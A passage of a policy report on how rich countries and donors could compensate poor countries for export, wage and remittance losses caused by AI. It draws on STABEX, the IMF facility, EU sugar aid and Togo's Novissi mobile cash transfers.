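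The IMF's Compensatory Financing Facility, set up in 1963 to help countries through temporary falls in exports, offered loans instead of grants. It measured each fall by comparing a year's exports with a five-year average centred on that year, so it relied on forecasts for the following two years. Countries had to repay within about five years. They stopped using the facility after the IMF tightened the rules in 2000, and the IMF abolished it in 2009.

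Both formulas would work badly if AI caused a permanent loss. Suppose a country's exports fall from $100 million a year to $60 million and stay there. The table shows simplified results that assume accurate forecasts and no limits on funding.

| Years after the fall | Lost exports | STABEX payment | IMF loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $40 million | $40 million | $16 million |
| 2 | $40 million | $30 million | $8 million |
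| 3 | $40 million | $20 million | $0 |
| 4 | $40 million | $10 million | $0 |
| 5 | $40 million | $0 | $0 |

STABEX would cover half of the five-year loss and then stop, because its reference level would have fallen to match the lower exports. The IMF would lend $24 million, which the country would soon have to repay. If exports recovered after one bad year, the IMF would lend $32 million for that year, twice what it would lend for the same year if the loss were permanent. A formula for AI would need to keep the old level of exports as its reference for longer, perhaps ten years, and reduce payments on a fixed schedule to give the country time to develop other exports.

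European aid to sugar exporters did deal with a permanent loss. For three decades, Europe bought about 1.3 million tonnes of sugar a year from its partner countries, often at far above the world price. It then cut the price by 36 per cent between 2006 and 2009, from about €520 a tonne to €335. At the old volume, that would cost the exporters about €240 million a year. Europe promised 18 countries roughly €1.28 billion for 2006 to 2013, or €160 million a year. It compensated its own beet farmers for about 64 per cent of their loss through direct payments.

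The exporters' money went to governments, often in stages as they completed agreed reforms. The last budget came four years after the final price cut. Mauritius used its share well, closing most of its mills, paying workers to retire and moving into refined and speciality sugars. St Kitts and Nevis shut its sugar industry in 2005, before any of the money arrived.

Europe paid partly because it had caused the loss itself, on a known date, and had a treaty with the countries affected. With AI, thousands of companies separately decide to buy software or robots, and no government has to admit responsibility. A compensation scheme would probably have to pay for any large fall in exports, whatever the cause, as STABEX did.

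### Paying people who have no payslip

Rich countries usually use unemployment insurance, which relies on employers' records, to support people who lose their jobs. Only 18 per cent of unemployed people worldwide receive such benefits, and fewer than 8 per cent in sub-Saharan Africa, according to the German research institute GIGA (2026).

A scheme based on payslips would also miss many of the people who lose money. In the example of the 25 clerks who started selling meals, the clerks lost $3,600 a month in total. The 100 existing food sellers, who have no payslips, lost $2,400, or 40 per cent of the combined loss.

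Togo showed in 2020 that a poor country can pay informal workers quickly. Its Novissi programme supported people who had lost income because of pandemic restrictions. Applicants dialled a short code on a basic mobile phone and entered the number on their voter card. The voter register, which the government had updated a few months earlier, listed each person's home area and occupation, so a computer could check who qualified. Those who qualified received money on their phones, often within minutes. Women got 12,250 CFA francs a month, about $20, and men a little less. The first phase reached more than half a million people.

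The register listed people's occupations at the time they registered, so a claims clerk who had just begun selling meals would still count as a clerk and might not qualify. It also couldn't show who was poor. For a later phase in rural areas, researchers used satellite images to find the poorest districts and patterns of phone use to estimate which people in them were poorest. The charity GiveDirectly provided the money.

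Aiken, Bellue and colleagues (2022) found that this method wrongly excluded 4 to 21 per cent fewer poor people than the geographic methods Togo's government had considered. But it excluded 9 to 35 per cent more than a complete register of household living conditions would have, though Togo had no such register. People without their own phone number are the hardest to reach.

After a sudden loss of export jobs, the simplest approach may be to pay every adult in the worst-hit neighbourhoods. For $2,500 a month, a government could give $100 to each of the 25 former clerks or $20 to each of the 125 sellers, who now include those clerks. Paying all the sellers would restore most of what the existing sellers lost, but it would leave the former clerks with $76 a month instead of the $200 they used to earn. It would also avoid the need to decide who counts as a victim of AI.

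Cash from abroad also brings new money into the area, as the export wage did, and the Kenyan study of GiveDirectly's transfers found that neighbours benefited too. Another trial in Kenya suggests that it matters how long people are promised payments. Banerjee, Faye and colleagues (2023) compared villages where adults received about $22.50 a month for two years, the same amount for 12 years, or a single lump sum. After about two years, people had not reduced their total work. Those who expected 12 years of payments had started more businesses than those who expected two, although both groups had received the same amount so far. A fund that must ask donors for money every year would lose some of this benefit.

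### Dependence, capture and broken promises

A country that relies on foreign AI may have to do what the supplier's government wants. Clare and colleagues point out that some leading states may see this influence as a reason to share. Access to AI leaves a country more exposed to this pressure than money does, because a supplier can switch off a hospital's diagnostic system but can't take back money it has already given. An open model on a local computer keeps working, but it gradually becomes outdated. It also can't be recalled if somebody uses it for a cyberattack, so governments that worry about misuse may prefer to share defensive tools and supervised access.

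Recipient governments can misuse the money. STABEX paid treasuries, and coffee growers often received little of the money. Sending payments straight to people's phones leaves fewer chances to steal, but a ruling party could still keep its opponents off the register. The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, which has disbursed more than $65 billion since 2002, ties payments to results and has an independent inspector general. Donors could apply similar checks to cash transfers by publishing how many people were paid in each district. But payments that bypass the treasury don't replace the taxes that used to pay teachers.

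Sharing AI's gains could slow innovation if it meant moving large numbers of advanced chips away from the leading developers, which could delay medical advances that poor countries also need. Taxes on profits that come from market power or luck are less of a concern, because companies would have done the same work for less. Korinek and Stiglitz similarly argue that inventors would lose little if poor countries could use their patented inventions for free, because inventors earn most of their income in rich countries.

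The weakest part of nearly every proposal is its reliance on donors to keep their promises. Poor countries need the most help when AI is also disrupting rich countries, whose voters will want the money for themselves. Donors could make long-term pledges legally binding now, as they did for vaccines. They may also have selfish reasons to pay. Clare and colleagues suggest that countries could offer a share of AI's benefits in return for following common safety standards, or to win allies and markets. Such motives could last longer than generosity, but they favour countries with something to offer, and Lesotho, for example, has much less to bargain with than Indonesia.

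### Matching the payment to the loss

No single instrument suits every channel through which AI could reduce incomes in poor countries.

| Channel | What the country loses | Instrument that fits best | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service exports | Wages, foreign currency, income tax | Grants triggered by a fall in export revenue, partly paid as cash to households | Work experience for beginners |
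| Factory exports | Mostly jobs that never arrive | Long-term transfers or a share fund | The skills people learn in factories |
| Commodity prices | Export and royalty revenue | Loans for a temporary fall, grants for a permanent one | Artisanal miners and small farmers, unless the state pays them |
| Remittances | Household cash and foreign currency | Cash transfers to districts that depend on migrants | The chance to work abroad |
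| Capital flows | Affordable loans | Development-bank loans or bonds backed by donors' pledges | Existing debts |
| Import prices | Savings that foreign AI suppliers keep | Open models and competition policy | People who buy little from abroad |

Grants for lost service exports are the easiest to design, because clients pay through banks, so a government can document the drop in revenue. They would also be affordable at first. If a country lost $500 million a year in outsourcing revenue, replacing half of it would take $250 million, a little over a third of what 1 per cent of Anthropic's annualized revenue would raise.

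Factory jobs that never arrive are much harder to compensate for. All the precedents paid for measurable losses, and a country that never had garment factories has no such loss. It would have received nothing from STABEX, and it has no laid-off workers to register. Yet these missing jobs may be the largest loss for the poorest countries. Only a payment based on poverty or population would cover them, and donors, who are already cutting aid, would probably see such a payment as ordinary aid.
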